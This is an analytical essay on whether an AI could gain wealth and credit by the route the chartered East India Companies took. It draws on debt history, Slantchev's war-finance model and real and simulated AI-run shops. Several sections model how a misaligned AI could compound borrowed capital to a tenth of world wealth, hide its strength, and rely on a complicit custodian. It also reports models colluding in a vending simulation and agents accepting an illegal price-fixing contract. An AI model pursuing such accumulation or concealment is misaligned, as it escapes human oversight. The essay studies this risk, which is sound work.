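Evidence from recent decades on whether democracies borrow on better terms is mixed. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, review a study of eighty developing countries in 1971–97, in which democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts. Another study, of fifty developing countries in 1987–2003, found that democracies got no better credit ratings. Beaulieu and her co-authors think these comparisons leave out countries that never got into the bond market. In 1987–2003, Moody's and Standard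 & Poor's rated democracies in 67 per cent of country-years and autocracies in 17 per cent. The rated autocracies were an unusual group, mostly oil-rich kingdoms, stable regimes in big emerging markets such as China, and dictatorships of strategic interest to the West.

Beaulieu and colleagues conclude that democracies' main advantage is being able to borrow at all, and that lower interest rates come second. This describes the pattern convincingly, but the cause is less clear, because over a longer period the rated democracies had nearly three times the income per head of the rated autocracies. Beaulieu and colleagues reply that the democracies were rich partly because they had good institutions.

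The Company doesn't fit this theory well, because the bankers of Benares had no vote in Parliament and their main way to punish it was to refuse the next loan. An AI's lenders, if it had any, would also have no vote over it, so they would need some comparable threat.

### Debts that only victory can repay

Borrowing also changes the peace terms a side can accept. *Borrowed Power* (Slantchev 2012) models two sides competing for a prize worth 1. Each decides how much to borrow and then how much to arm, and its chance of winning a war is its share of the total forces, as in the simplest version of Hoffman's tournament. They then bargain over the prize. War destroys part of it, and the winner takes the rest. A side repays its debts if it wins or makes peace, but repudiates them if it loses.

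Economists usually treat war as a puzzle, because both sides could save the cost of fighting by agreeing on the likely result in advance. In Slantchev's model there is sometimes no agreement to be had. This happens when

*p₂d₁ + p₁d₂ > 1 − π*

where *d₁* and *d₂* are the two debts, *p₁* and *p₂* the chances of winning, and *π* the part of the prize that survives the war. On the left is the debt the two sides together can expect to escape by fighting and losing. On the right is what the war destroys.

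Suppose two evenly matched sides are fighting over a prize worth 1, war destroys a tenth of it, and each side owes 0.15, which it repays only if it wins or makes peace. Each can expect 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.15) = 0.375 from fighting. To do as well from peace after repaying its debt, each needs at least 0.525 of the prize. Together they need 1.05, so no division of the prize satisfies both. If each owed only 0.05, each would accept 0.475 and they could make peace.

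Slantchev proves that sides will run up debts so large that they rule out peace if war is cheap enough and one side starts with far fewer resources than the other. In one example, the poorer side has resources of 0.05 to its rival's 0.90 and must spend 1.2 times as much as its rival to raise the same force. It borrows about 0.33, more than six times what it owns, which raises its chance of winning from about 4 per cent to about 26 per cent. If it loses, the lenders bear the loss.

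The loans in this example are free of interest, which overstates the benefit of borrowing. When Slantchev adds interest, lenders who expect a war require the gross return on a safe investment divided by the borrower's chance of winning. If a safe investment pays 5 per cent, they require 1.31 back for each 1 lent to a side with an 80 per cent chance, and 2.10 if the chance is even. They would require about four times their money from the poor side in the example, which is more than the whole prize, so nobody would make that loan. Slantchev proves that borrowing can still make war inevitable, but under narrower conditions.

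He thinks the model applies best to wars already under way, and his clearest case is Sweden in the Thirty Years War. The Swedish Crown financed its army in Germany partly by withholding the soldiers' wages, and regiments refused to disband until they were paid. Sweden's negotiators demanded a settlement large enough to cover the arrears. The Germans refused, and the war went on until they agreed to pay 5 million talers. In the meantime the Swedes had taken loot worth an estimated 11 million from Bregenz and Prague.

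Unpaid wages can also rush an army into defeat. In 1522 unpaid Swiss mercenaries threatened to leave the French army defending Milan. To keep them, its commander attacked at Bicocca and lost.

Slantchev's model explains why an indebted side may refuse to stop fighting, but it does little to predict who wins. It also leaves out repayment from taxes over many years, which the debt-capacity formula covers. The formula better fits a state like Britain that can pledge a steady income, while the model better fits a borrower that can hope to repay only by winning.

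The model gives some support to Ege Erdil's view that AIs that were already rich would have little reason to take over. When both sides are rich relative to the prize, neither borrows and they settle. The risk of war comes from a poor borrower that is moderately good at turning money into force. In the example with 0.05 against 0.90, war breaks out if the poor side's cost of raising a given force is between about 0.53 and 1.76 times its rival's. With higher costs, the poor side accepts what it can get, and with lower costs, it borrows and the richer side gives way without a fight, which is close to the peaceful surrender that worried Patel. However, the model assumes that both sides know each other's strength, and a misaligned AI would probably hide its own.

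### From a billion dollars to a tenth of the world

Credit can also help an AI that fights nobody. Imagine one that owns $1 billion in a world with $500 trillion of wealth, growing at 5 per cent a year. It starts with two millionths of the total. If its capital doubles every year, its share after *t* years is

*share = (1 ÷ 500,000) × (2 ÷ 1.05)ᵗ*

and it reaches a tenth after about 17 years.

Suppose the AI now borrows a dollar at 10 per cent for every dollar it owns at the start of each year. Its own dollar and the borrowed one become four dollars. It pays back $1.10 and keeps $2.90, so its own capital multiplies by 2.9 each year instead of doubling. It reaches a tenth of world wealth after about 11 years.

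The $500 trillion is a round assumption. InvestmentNews' *Hong Kong dethrones Switzerland as the world's top wealth hub* gives global fortunes of $333 trillion, using Boston Consulting Group figures that seem to cover only financial wealth. With that total, the AI would need about 16 years without loans and 10 with them. The 5 per cent growth rate may be a little low. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* puts growth in personal wealth worldwide, measured in dollars, at 4.2 per cent in 2023, 4.6 per cent in 2024 and 10.8 per cent in 2025. If wealth grew by 10 per cent every year, the AI would need about 18 years without loans and about 11 with them.

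The AI's yearly return matters much more than any of these, as the same sum shows for lower returns:

| Yearly return on capital | Years to a tenth of world wealth, own money only | Years if it borrows a dollar at 10 per cent for each dollar it owns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 17 | 11 |
| 50 per cent | 30 | 18 |
| 20 per cent | 81 | 51 |
| 10 per cent | 233 | 233 |

Borrowing multiplies the gap between what the capital earns and what the loan costs. In the bottom row there is no gap, so the loan is useless. In the top row the gap is so wide that the interest rate hardly matters. Doubling the rate to 20 per cent would delay the AI by less than five months, whereas the same change halves the time a state at war can hold out. For a very profitable borrower, getting a loan matters more than the interest rate, so the finding on access to credit by Beaulieu and her co-authors is more relevant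 to AI than the one on ratings.

Debt also magnifies losses. If the AI's investments lose 45 per cent in a bad year, it is left with $1.10 for every dollar of its own that it started with, all of which it owes to its lenders. Without the loan it would still have 55 cents on the dollar, and would recover the loss in less than a year once its money was doubling annually again. Borrowing therefore saves the AI six years, provided nothing goes badly wrong during the eleven years it still needs.

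### Why the doubling would stop

The example breaks down before the end. In its seventeenth year the AI that doesn't borrow gains about $66 trillion, while the world's total wealth grows by only $55 trillion. So either the rest of the world gets poorer that year, or the AI has made the world economy grow much faster than 5 per cent.

Growth would probably slow well before that, first because the AI's own purchases would raise prices. A buyer can get a thousand shares in a company at roughly the market price, but to get a tenth of the company it must tempt owners who had no plans to sell, and each further block costs more. The same goes for chips, power stations and land. Selling a large holding pushes the price down, so the AI's wealth on paper would exceed what it could raise quickly.

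Good investments also run out. An AI with a billion dollars can put it wherever returns are best. If the money doubles every year, the AI has about a trillion to invest after ten years, and it must earn the same rate of return on all of it to keep doubling its money. Each year of doubling takes about as many new opportunities as all the earlier years combined.

If the AI makes its money by a better method, competitors will try to copy that method, and as they succeed, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later generalized this argument, saying that people could imitate whatever strategy an AI used to gain influence. An AI might keep its method secret, but that would make borrowing harder, since lenders like to know where the profits come from.

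Suppose these pressures cut the AI's return from 100 per cent to 20 per cent once it has a trillion dollars. Without borrowing, it reaches a trillion in ten years and then owns about an eighth of one per cent of world wealth. It needs about another 33 years to own a tenth of world wealth. Even this is very fast by historical standards. On Roy's estimates, the revenue of the Company's territories grew about 2.7 times between 1764 and 1800, less than the AI's capital grows in a single year when it borrows.

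### When an early share lasts

A large share of the world's wealth only helps an AI that can keep it, and large fortunes have usually shrunk over time. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) asks why, and whether AI would change this. He starts with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls the resources they produce tomorrow. If everyone reinvested everything, total resources would grow and each person's share would stay the same. If some people spend while others save, the savers slowly end up with nearly everything. In this model, a windfall of 1 per cent of the world's resources could remain 1 per cent for a very long time.

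Christiano calls this model empirically untenable, mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation, since children don't reliably share their parents' values. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital also receives only about 0.3 per cent of world output, because most output goes to wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, and owners die and leave their property to managers and heirs who want somewhat different things.

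Christiano thinks machine intelligence could reverse all of these. An owner could probably, in time, give new machines exactly the values it wanted. Once cheap machines had pushed human wages below subsistence, someone who owned 1 per cent of the capital would also own about 1 per cent of the machine workers and collect their earnings. Machines that could argue as well as people might win political representation and resist redistribution. A machine manager that shared the owner's values could be replaced by copies of itself indefinitely. Machine intelligence might then fix the distribution of influence for a very long time, possibly leaving a large part of it with machines whose values are alien to ours. He considers this plausible but far from certain.

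His argument is a better explanation of how an AI might keep a large share than of how it would get one. An AI with $1 billion that earned the same return as everyone else would keep its share of two millionths. Reinvesting more than others would help very little. If all capital earned 7 per cent, and other owners spent enough to grow at 5 while the AI reinvested everything, it would need nearly six centuries to reach a tenth of the total. To get there in decades, it would have to earn far more than other investors for many years, and in the world Christiano describes, other investors own capable machines too.

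Whether the AI could keep its early gains depends on how far machines had replaced human labour. It could avoid the problem of heirs quite soon, if it could make copies of itself that kept its goals, though a misaligned AI is itself a machine that didn't turn out as its makers wanted. While people still do most of the world's work, most of the world's income goes to them as wages, and the AI gets a share of that only by selling its own labour. Taxation and confiscation look like the hardest to escape. Christiano's answer to them depends on machines having political representation, and an AI that owned a great deal before it was represented would be an easy target for a government short of money.

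## How the chartered companies earned the trust of investors and lenders

The first investors in the English East India Company also worried about governments short of money. Dari-Mattiacci (2017), in *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation*, argues that investors kept the right to withdraw their capital because it protected them from Queen Elizabeth and her successors, who could take the profits. Investors also had to trust the Company's directors, who were spending their money on ships that might be away for three years.

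In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, merchants had handled such risks by keeping each venture short. Partners paid for a voyage, divided the proceeds when the ships came home and dissolved the partnership. The English Company similarly raised money through terminable stocks, which were to return investors' capital, with any profit, after a set number of years. Jennings (2024), in *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, explains that the time limit gave the directors a reason to behave well, because they would soon have to ask for money again.

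The drawback of a closing date is that the company has little reason to build anything that will outlast it. Suppose a fort costs 100 and saves the owners 10 a year. At 6.25 per cent interest, the going rate in Amsterdam around 1610, ten years of savings are worth about 73 today, while permanent savings are worth 160. A company that must close in ten years therefore loses money on the fort unless the next investors agree to pay for it.

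Dari-Mattiacci thinks this held the English back. By the end of the seventeenth century the Dutch company kept up to 100 ships in Asia for security and local trade, so its cargo ships could load and leave. English cargo ships had to stay longer to do that work as well. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of capital, because the Dutch company also had a government pressing it to fight.

### How Dutch investors lost the right to leave

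In 1602 the Estates General, the Dutch Republic's governing assembly, merged the country's competing Asian ventures into the Dutch East India Company (VOC, its Dutch initials). The charter gave the company a 21-year monopoly. Investors put in 6.4 million guilders, which the directors were to return after ten years. Until then, investors could sell their shares to one another and were not liable for the company's debts. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) follows the company's finances through its first two decades and shows how quickly this plan failed.

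The directors had expected to pay for each fleet by selling the cargo of the one before. But the war against Spain and Portugal kept ships and soldiers in Asia, and by 1609 it was costing over 400,000 guilders a year, nearly everything the company earned from sales. Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded the second fleet, saw that the closing date made the war harder to fund. The existing shareholders had no reason to pay for forts that would soon belong to somebody else, and new investors would not subscribe to a successor company that had no secure position in Asia. He advised the government to ignore the closing date. Isaac Lemaire, a former director, protested that this would be illegal and unfair, and later speculated against the company's shares.

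The directors tried to buy off the shareholders by announcing dividends totalling 162.5 per cent between 1610 and 1612, enough to return everyone's capital with 6.25 per cent interest for each of the ten years. They didn't have the cash, so they offered most of the dividends in spices, valued at the company's own official prices. Most shareholders refused. In July 1612 the Estates General let the company skip the liquidation anyway, and those who had turned down the spices waited until 1616 for the last of their money.

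The VOC got its permanent capital by breaking a promise to its shareholders, with the state's permission. This is in tension with the argument by Dari-Mattiacci and his co-authors in *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017) that investors will let a company lock in their capital only where political institutions limit the risk of expropriation. A 2013 draft of the paper acknowledges that the state overruled the shareholders' rights in 1612 and argues that long-term profits eventually made up for it. That may be true, but the shareholders could not have known it in 1612.

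Investors still had the right to sell their shares. When an investor sells, the buyer pays him and takes his place, so no money leaves the business. The company keeps its ships and forts, and an investor who needs cash or dislikes the directors can leave. However, his protection depends on the share price. If buyers also distrust the directors, he sells at a loss.

Gelderblom and colleagues think the decision of 1612 prevented the VOC from raising more share capital, because the investors it had disregarded were unlikely to buy new shares without firm guarantees. The company had to borrow instead, and lenders needed different assurances.

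### From the directors' debts to the company's

At first, people who lent to the VOC were really lending to its directors, who signed the bonds and pledged their own goods. In 1611 the company's office in Middelburg put off paying import duties for so long that the province of Zeeland threatened the directors there with prison. Directors were reluctant to borrow much on these terms.

The company's directors tried several ways around the problem. In 1613 they bought an insurance policy under which underwriters would pay the difference if the next fleet's cargo sold for less than 3.2 million guilders. Shareholders took on over 95 per cent of the risk in return for a 5 per cent premium. The company could probably have claimed on the policy but never did, perhaps because it still owed many of the underwriters their dividends. In 1617 the directors of its six regional offices agreed to share liability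 for the company's debts in proportion to each office's share of the capital. They required future directors to sign as well, because they still saw the debts as owed by individuals and did not think the company could owe money in its own name.

The 1617 agreement allowed much heavier borrowing. The debt reached about 5 million guilders in May 1620 and over 8 million in March 1623, more than the shareholders had originally invested and enough to bankrupt every director. A court ruling in 1621 gave the directors a way to avoid personal liability. Clerks in Amsterdam had forged share transfers, and the Supreme Court of Holland and Zeeland ruled that the company, not its directors, was liable to the victims. By July 1622 the Middelburg office was issuing bonds that bookkeepers signed without pledging anything of their own. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors resolved that bonds should state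 that lenders had no claim on the person or property of whoever signed them.

Permanent capital gave lenders something to fall back on when they gave up their claim on a director. Shareholders could no longer take their money out, so it stayed in the business, where lenders could reach it. Jennings notes that locked-in capital also protects a firm's assets from its owners' private creditors. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, his creditors can take his shares but can't break up the company's ships and warehouses to get his portion.

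Published accounts did little to create trust, mainly because the VOC didn't publish any. From 1606 its regional offices inspected one another's books, which made them more willing to lend to each other. Shareholders had no such access and very little power over the directors. Jongh (2010) links this lack of power to the conflict that broke out when the charter came up for renewal in 1622, when shareholders campaigned in pamphlets for full accounts before any renewal. The company got its new charter after promising that a committee of shareholders could draft accounts for publication, but the directors then obstructed the committee until it gave up. Outsiders had to judge the company by its dividends, its share price and whether it paid its debts on time.

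Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that the directors improvised each of these arrangements to relieve a shortage of cash, without an overall plan. They also doubt that the Western corporation was inherently better at raising money. Societies where families and clans could supply capital had less need of corporations, and their methods may have worked as well or better. The Company soon borrowed from Indian banking houses, which operated without charters.

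### England's slower route

Historians long held that the English Company acquired permanent capital in 1657, when Oliver Cromwell gave it a new charter and it launched its New General Stock. Dari-Mattiacci links the date to the civil war, after which Parliament kept a closer watch on the crown's power to tax and wage war, so investors had less need for the right to withdraw their money.

The charter is lost, but Jennings thinks it probably did not make the Company's capital permanent. According to *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital*, investors subscribed in 1657 on terms that still let them withdraw, and they would have had a chance to do so in December 1664. Jennings makes a plausible case that new terms in March 1665 removed this right, though that document is also lost and its contents survive only in a footnote to a volume of the Company's minutes published in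 1925. If he is right, investors gave up the right by contract, after seven years in which they could watch how the directors behaved.

Some of what they saw was encouraging. The Company had changed how it allotted votes among shareholders and had banned dividends in goods. In 1661 it adopted a rule that dividends should come only from profits, although it didn't always follow the rule. Such a rule matters to lenders as well as shareholders, because a company that pays dividends out of capital gives its owners money it may need to repay its debts. Trading in the shares also grew during the 1660s and 1670s, which made it easier for shareholders to sell.

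Jennings attributes the state's support to saltpetre, which England needed for gunpowder but could hardly produce. Royal agents dug up people's chicken coops and lavatories to find it, yet collected only about 170 tons in 1628. The civil war and Cromwell's campaigns made the need more urgent. In 1656 two merchants, Maurice Thomson and Martin Noell, brought in 600 tons from India, where it was plentiful, and Thomson became the Company's governor the following year. Because the state depended on the Company for gunpowder, it had a reason to uphold the Company's monopoly even without good faith.

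With its capital secure, the Company borrowed and built more. It valued its forts and other fixed property at £216,483 in 1678 and £719,465 in 1685. The later figure was nearly twice what its shareholders had paid in. Jennings ties the growth of its borrowing partly to the Stop of the Exchequer of 1672, when Charles II suspended repayments on much of his debt, giving lenders good reason to look for another borrower.

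The state wanted money in return for its backing. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival East India company in return for a loan to the government, and the two companies did not merge until 1709. *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* dates the final step in making the Company's capital permanent to 1698 as well, when the Company lent its entire share capital to the crown. The crown could in theory repay the loan and free the capital, but in practice it couldn't. Because the government now owed the Company money, ruining the Company would have damaged the government's own credit. *Making Money, Making Empires* (Bowen 2014) describes the Company as embedding itself at the heart of the British state and the City of London, as part of the monied interest alongside the Bank of England.

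### Did Parliament make the king's debts safe?

Schultz and Weingast's explanation of why lenders trust some states builds on *Constitutions and Commitment*, a 1989 article by Barry Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North. North and Weingast argued that the Stuart kings were bad borrowers because nobody could make them keep their promises. The kings forced their subjects to lend them money, repaid it late and dismissed judges who opposed them. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, judges became more independent, and any future king knew that Parliament could replace him. Many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had friends there, which made their money safer.

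North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the English government could borrow. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million by 1697, far more than lenders had ever trusted the Stuarts with. The interest rate fell from 14 per cent early in the 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade.

In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh used British interest rates from 1690 to 1790 to test the claim that the Glorious Revolution made government borrowing cheaper. They found that rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution and responded to wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that much of the eventual fall in British rates had causes outside the British constitution. Dutch public debt per head remained larger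 than Britain's until about 1780. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that institutional reform does not bring cheap credit quickly.

Sussman and Yafeh's evidence undermines the idea that lenders cut their rates as soon as the constitution changed. It does less to weaken the claim about the amount borrowed, since the government could suddenly borrow many times more. Wars also increased its need to borrow, though, so its debt would have grown somewhat under any constitution. Most likely, the new rules gave the government access to the market, and a long record of repayment then lowered its rate. Beaulieu and her co-authors similarly found that modern democracies benefit more from being able to borrow at all than from borrowing at lower rates.

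### Bankers and rulers in India

The Company raised about nine-tenths of its war finance in India, and English institutions were of limited use to a banker in Surat or Benares. Subramanian (1987), in *Banias and the British*, judges that credit from the Banias, the trading and banking communities of Gujarat in western India, was vital to British success there in the second half of the eighteenth century.

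The Company's government in Bombay seemed a poor risk, because it had little trade of its own and often had to ask Bengal for money. Bankers moved that money with hundis, written orders to pay a sum in another city. An official in Bengal arranged with a Benares banker for a payment in Surat, the banker's agent there handed over the cash, and the banker recovered it in the east. In the 1780s Bengal sent Surat several sets of these bills a year. In 1795 an agent of one of the bankers, Manohardas Dwarkadas of Benares, told the English that his cash reserves came from the deposits of small and middling bankers in the city. Many people who never dealt with the Company were therefore lending to it indirectly.

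Subramanian says that Indian financiers supported new states for various reasons, and the letters and council minutes she cites suggest some of them in this case. The banker in Surat was relying on Bengal's taxes for repayment, however poor Bombay was. He also profited on the exchange when he moved money, enough that officials in Calcutta complained in 1795 about the bankers' influence on the rate. The Company had held the castle at Surat since 1759, so it could protect the people it borrowed from. A banker could lend for these reasons without admiring the Company, as long as he expected it to repay him and thought another ruler might not.

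Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy make a related argument about rulers in *Commitment and Conquest*. Historians usually credit the East India Company's success to its military strength, but Oak and Swamy point out that strength alone could have united its enemies, since a ruler who saw it conquer one kingdom could expect to be next. They argue that the Indian regimes did not unite because the Company's promises to them were more credible than their promises to one another.

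Suppose a ruler who joins his neighbour against the Company will keep his whole kingdom, worth 1, if the neighbour stands by him, which he thinks is 40 per cent likely. If he sides with the Company, he will keep land worth 0.6 if it honours the deal, which he thinks is 80 per cent likely. Joining his neighbour is then worth 0.4 to him, and siding with the Company is worth 0.48. The Company can win him over without being completely honest, as long as it is reliable enough, compared with the neighbour, to make up for its worse terms.

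The historical record partly supports this. In 1780 Mysore, the Marathas and Hyderabad formed a coalition against the Company, which survived by making a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782. By 1790 the Marathas and Hyderabad were fighting alongside the Company against Mysore, and after the victory in 1792 the Company shared the conquered land with them as agreed. In 1795 it stood aside while the Marathas defeated Hyderabad, which had hoped for its help, but Hyderabad still signed a closer alliance with the Company three years later.

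Oak and Swamy would say that Hyderabad trusted the Marathas even less than it trusted the Company. But a weak ruler may also sign a treaty out of fear, and his choice looks the same from the outside. The Peshwa's treaty of 1802, which he apparently hoped to escape once he was back in power, looks more like desperation than trust. Oak and Swamy's argument is most convincing for the years around 1790, when Hyderabad and the Marathas still had armies and could have chosen otherwise.

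### What a trusted borrower had

The Dutch and English companies acquired the things that made lenders trust them at different times and in different ways, but by the late eighteenth century the English Company had most of them. A lender considering an AI as a borrower would have reason to look for the same five:

1. A lasting identity, so that whoever owes the money today will still be there when it falls due. The VOC's directors had to make their successors sign for its debts because the company did not yet have this.
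2. Assets that lenders can seize, which for the Company meant ships, goods and the taxes it could pledge, and which locked-in capital kept from leaking back to shareholders.
3. A court that can bind the borrower. The ruling of 1621 concerned forged share transfers and not loans, but it gave lenders some reason to expect that a court would hold the VOC itself responsible for its debts. Indian bankers were weakest here, since the courts in the Company's own towns were unlikely to be their best protection against it.
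4. A record of repayment, which took the British government decades to build even after Parliament had tied the crown's hands.
5. A future worth protecting. If being able to borrow is worth £1 million a year to a firm, and money costs it 10 per cent, defaulting throws away about £10 million, so it gains by defaulting only if it owes more than that. A firm that will close in two years throws away less than £2 million, and lenders should trust it with much less.

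Lenders can do without one reason for trust if the others are strong. Indian bankers who lent to the East India Company had little help from courts, but they could see Bengal's revenue and knew the Company would want another loan the next year.

None of the five requires a borrower to keep all its promises, and the Company broke many. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive cheated the merchant Amir Chand, a member of the conspiracy before Plassey, by showing him a forged treaty that promised him a fortune. In 1781 Warren Hastings, the Governor-General, demanded more money from the ruler of Benares than they had agreed, and drove him out when he resisted. Yet the Company kept borrowing, and did much of its borrowing in Benares itself.

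Lenders judged the English East India Company mostly by how it treated lenders. The VOC had kept its credit in much the same way. It paid its bondholders but put off its shareholders, who could no longer withdraw their money, and as a result it could still borrow but could not sell new shares. Breaking a promise hurts a borrower only if the victim, or others who fear the same treatment, can withhold something the borrower needs. The English Company usually needed a defeated ruler only once, but it needed its bankers every year, so it had more reason to keep its promises to them.

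The Company even became a safer borrower by breaking some of its promises. It had promised the Mughal emperor 2.6 million rupees a year in return for the *diwani*, the right to tax Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, but it stopped paying him in the early 1770s. The emperor had no army that could collect the debt, and the money stayed in the treasury from which the Company repaid its loans.

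## Whether an AI could own, earn and borrow

A royal charter made the East India Company a legal person, so it could own ships, sign contracts and owe money. No AI is a legal person in the United States, so an AI accumulating resources would need a person or company to hold whatever it earned, received or borrowed. The evidence is best on earning, because several groups have let AI models run small businesses and recorded the financial results.

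### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, builds businesses for AI models to run. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it does this to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model runs a vending machine. Each task is simple, but the model's performance often gets worse as the run goes on. Backlund and Petersson pointed out that the ability to acquire capital is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful purposes as well as ordinary ones.

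Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later, harder version that simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Models start with $500 and are scored on the money they have at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In a variant where models compete for the same customers, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

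In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun and several universities published a larger test, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026). They gave each of five models 20 vending machines, 40,000 yuan and 180 simulated days. Goods took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and a trip to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, but they chose the profit margins and customers' sensitivity to price themselves. For comparison, they wrote a program that followed fixed rules for ordering and pricing.

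| Who ran the machines | Final assets (yuan) | Multiple of starting money | Yuan gained per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 7.7 | 1,117 |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 | 5.3 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 3.7 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 3.3 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 2.6 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 2.3 | 1,920 |

All fifteen runs, three per model, made money. Only GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, beat the fixed rules, and it did so in all three runs. Some of the other models' mistakes were elementary. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 unsold ones in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to hand out stock it didn't have, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines stood empty about a quarter of the time.

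These returns look more than enough for accumulating resources. The AI in the earlier example only doubled its money each year, while even the weakest model here more than doubled it in six months. But a program with almost no intelligence multiplied its money by five, which suggests that much of the profit came from the starting position of 20 machines on sites with established demand, at a rent of 4 yuan a day each.

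The models also could not reinvest on a larger scale. Each machine held at most 200 items, and nobody could buy a twenty-first machine. When Shi and colleagues compared an early month with a late one, daily growth in assets had fallen on average for all five models. They warn that changing conditions make the cause hard to isolate. Still, growth in a business that cannot expand has to slow eventually, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a model could earn on a million dollars.

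Computing costs hardly mattered in the simulation. By the researchers' estimates, the 180 days cost roughly $240 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 for DeepSeek.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs built the system and stocked the shelves. The first phase went badly. The shop lost money, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius for the job.

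Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check costs and delivery times before making an offer, a requirement Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York and London.

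Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. Neither objected when an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law has prohibited since 1958, and another employee had to tell them it was illegal.

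Claudius could not spend money on its own, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would check every purchase. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom ran a looser trial in which the AI started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The reporters had also talked it into giving away its inventory.

Anthropic suspects that many of these failures happened because the model was trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Project Vend may underestimate how well a misaligned AI that wanted money would do, because such an AI would have less reason to give things away. But many of the failures, including the onion contract, had nothing to do with kindness.

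The most ambitious attempt so far is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and décor, found painters online, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two employees. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it failed to schedule anybody for opening day.

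The shop lost $13,000 in its first month, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. By September, the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

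The true loss may be bigger than the fall in the balance. Rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over five months, which is nearly the whole fall, and two full-time employees must have cost a good deal as well. Unless the shop sold much more than its visitors noticed, Andon Labs probably paid some of these costs from other funds.

Petersson is much more optimistic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better than the AI at running the office vending machine. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Andon Labs now offers Pion, a platform on which people can hand their companies over to AI agents. He also grants that the AI does better in simpler businesses, and that cafés and shops are messier. The evidence from real shops is consistent with this. It suggests that an AI can earn a modest profit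 in a narrow business with people helping it, but so far gives little reason to think an AI could make a fortune by ordinary trade.

### Money from admirers

An AI could also get money without earning it, if people gave it some. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an X account created by Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, that posted the output of a language model. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. That October somebody launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by a running joke in the account's posts, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Within weeks, the coins in circulation were worth hundreds of millions of dollars at market prices. Admirers and promoters sent coins to a wallet associated with the account, bringing the wallet's value to more than $1 million on paper.

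Truth Terminal got further than Luna with far less work. It needed neither profits nor a record of repayment, because Andreessen expected nothing back and the coin's buyers hoped to resell at a higher price. An AI with a large enough audience might do this again. But Ayrey, a human, controlled the wallet and the account, and decided whether to buy what the model requested. Most of the fortune was also in a coin whose price depended on excitement, so its paper value overstated what a sale would have raised.

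An AI that wanted to get rich this way would therefore need its custodian's cooperation as well as the public's attention. An honest custodian would be an obstacle, but one who took a share of the money would want the AI to have more.

### A company with nobody in it

Only a legal person can own things, make binding contracts or go to court. A legal person can be a human being or an organization that the law treats like one, such as a company. Software is property, so if an AI agent buys a hundred candles, they belong to whoever authorized the purchase.

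Luna, an AI, told Sherwood News that it owned and operated Andon Market. The claim that it operated the business was roughly true, but Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and legally employs and pays the staff. Andon Labs says that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone.

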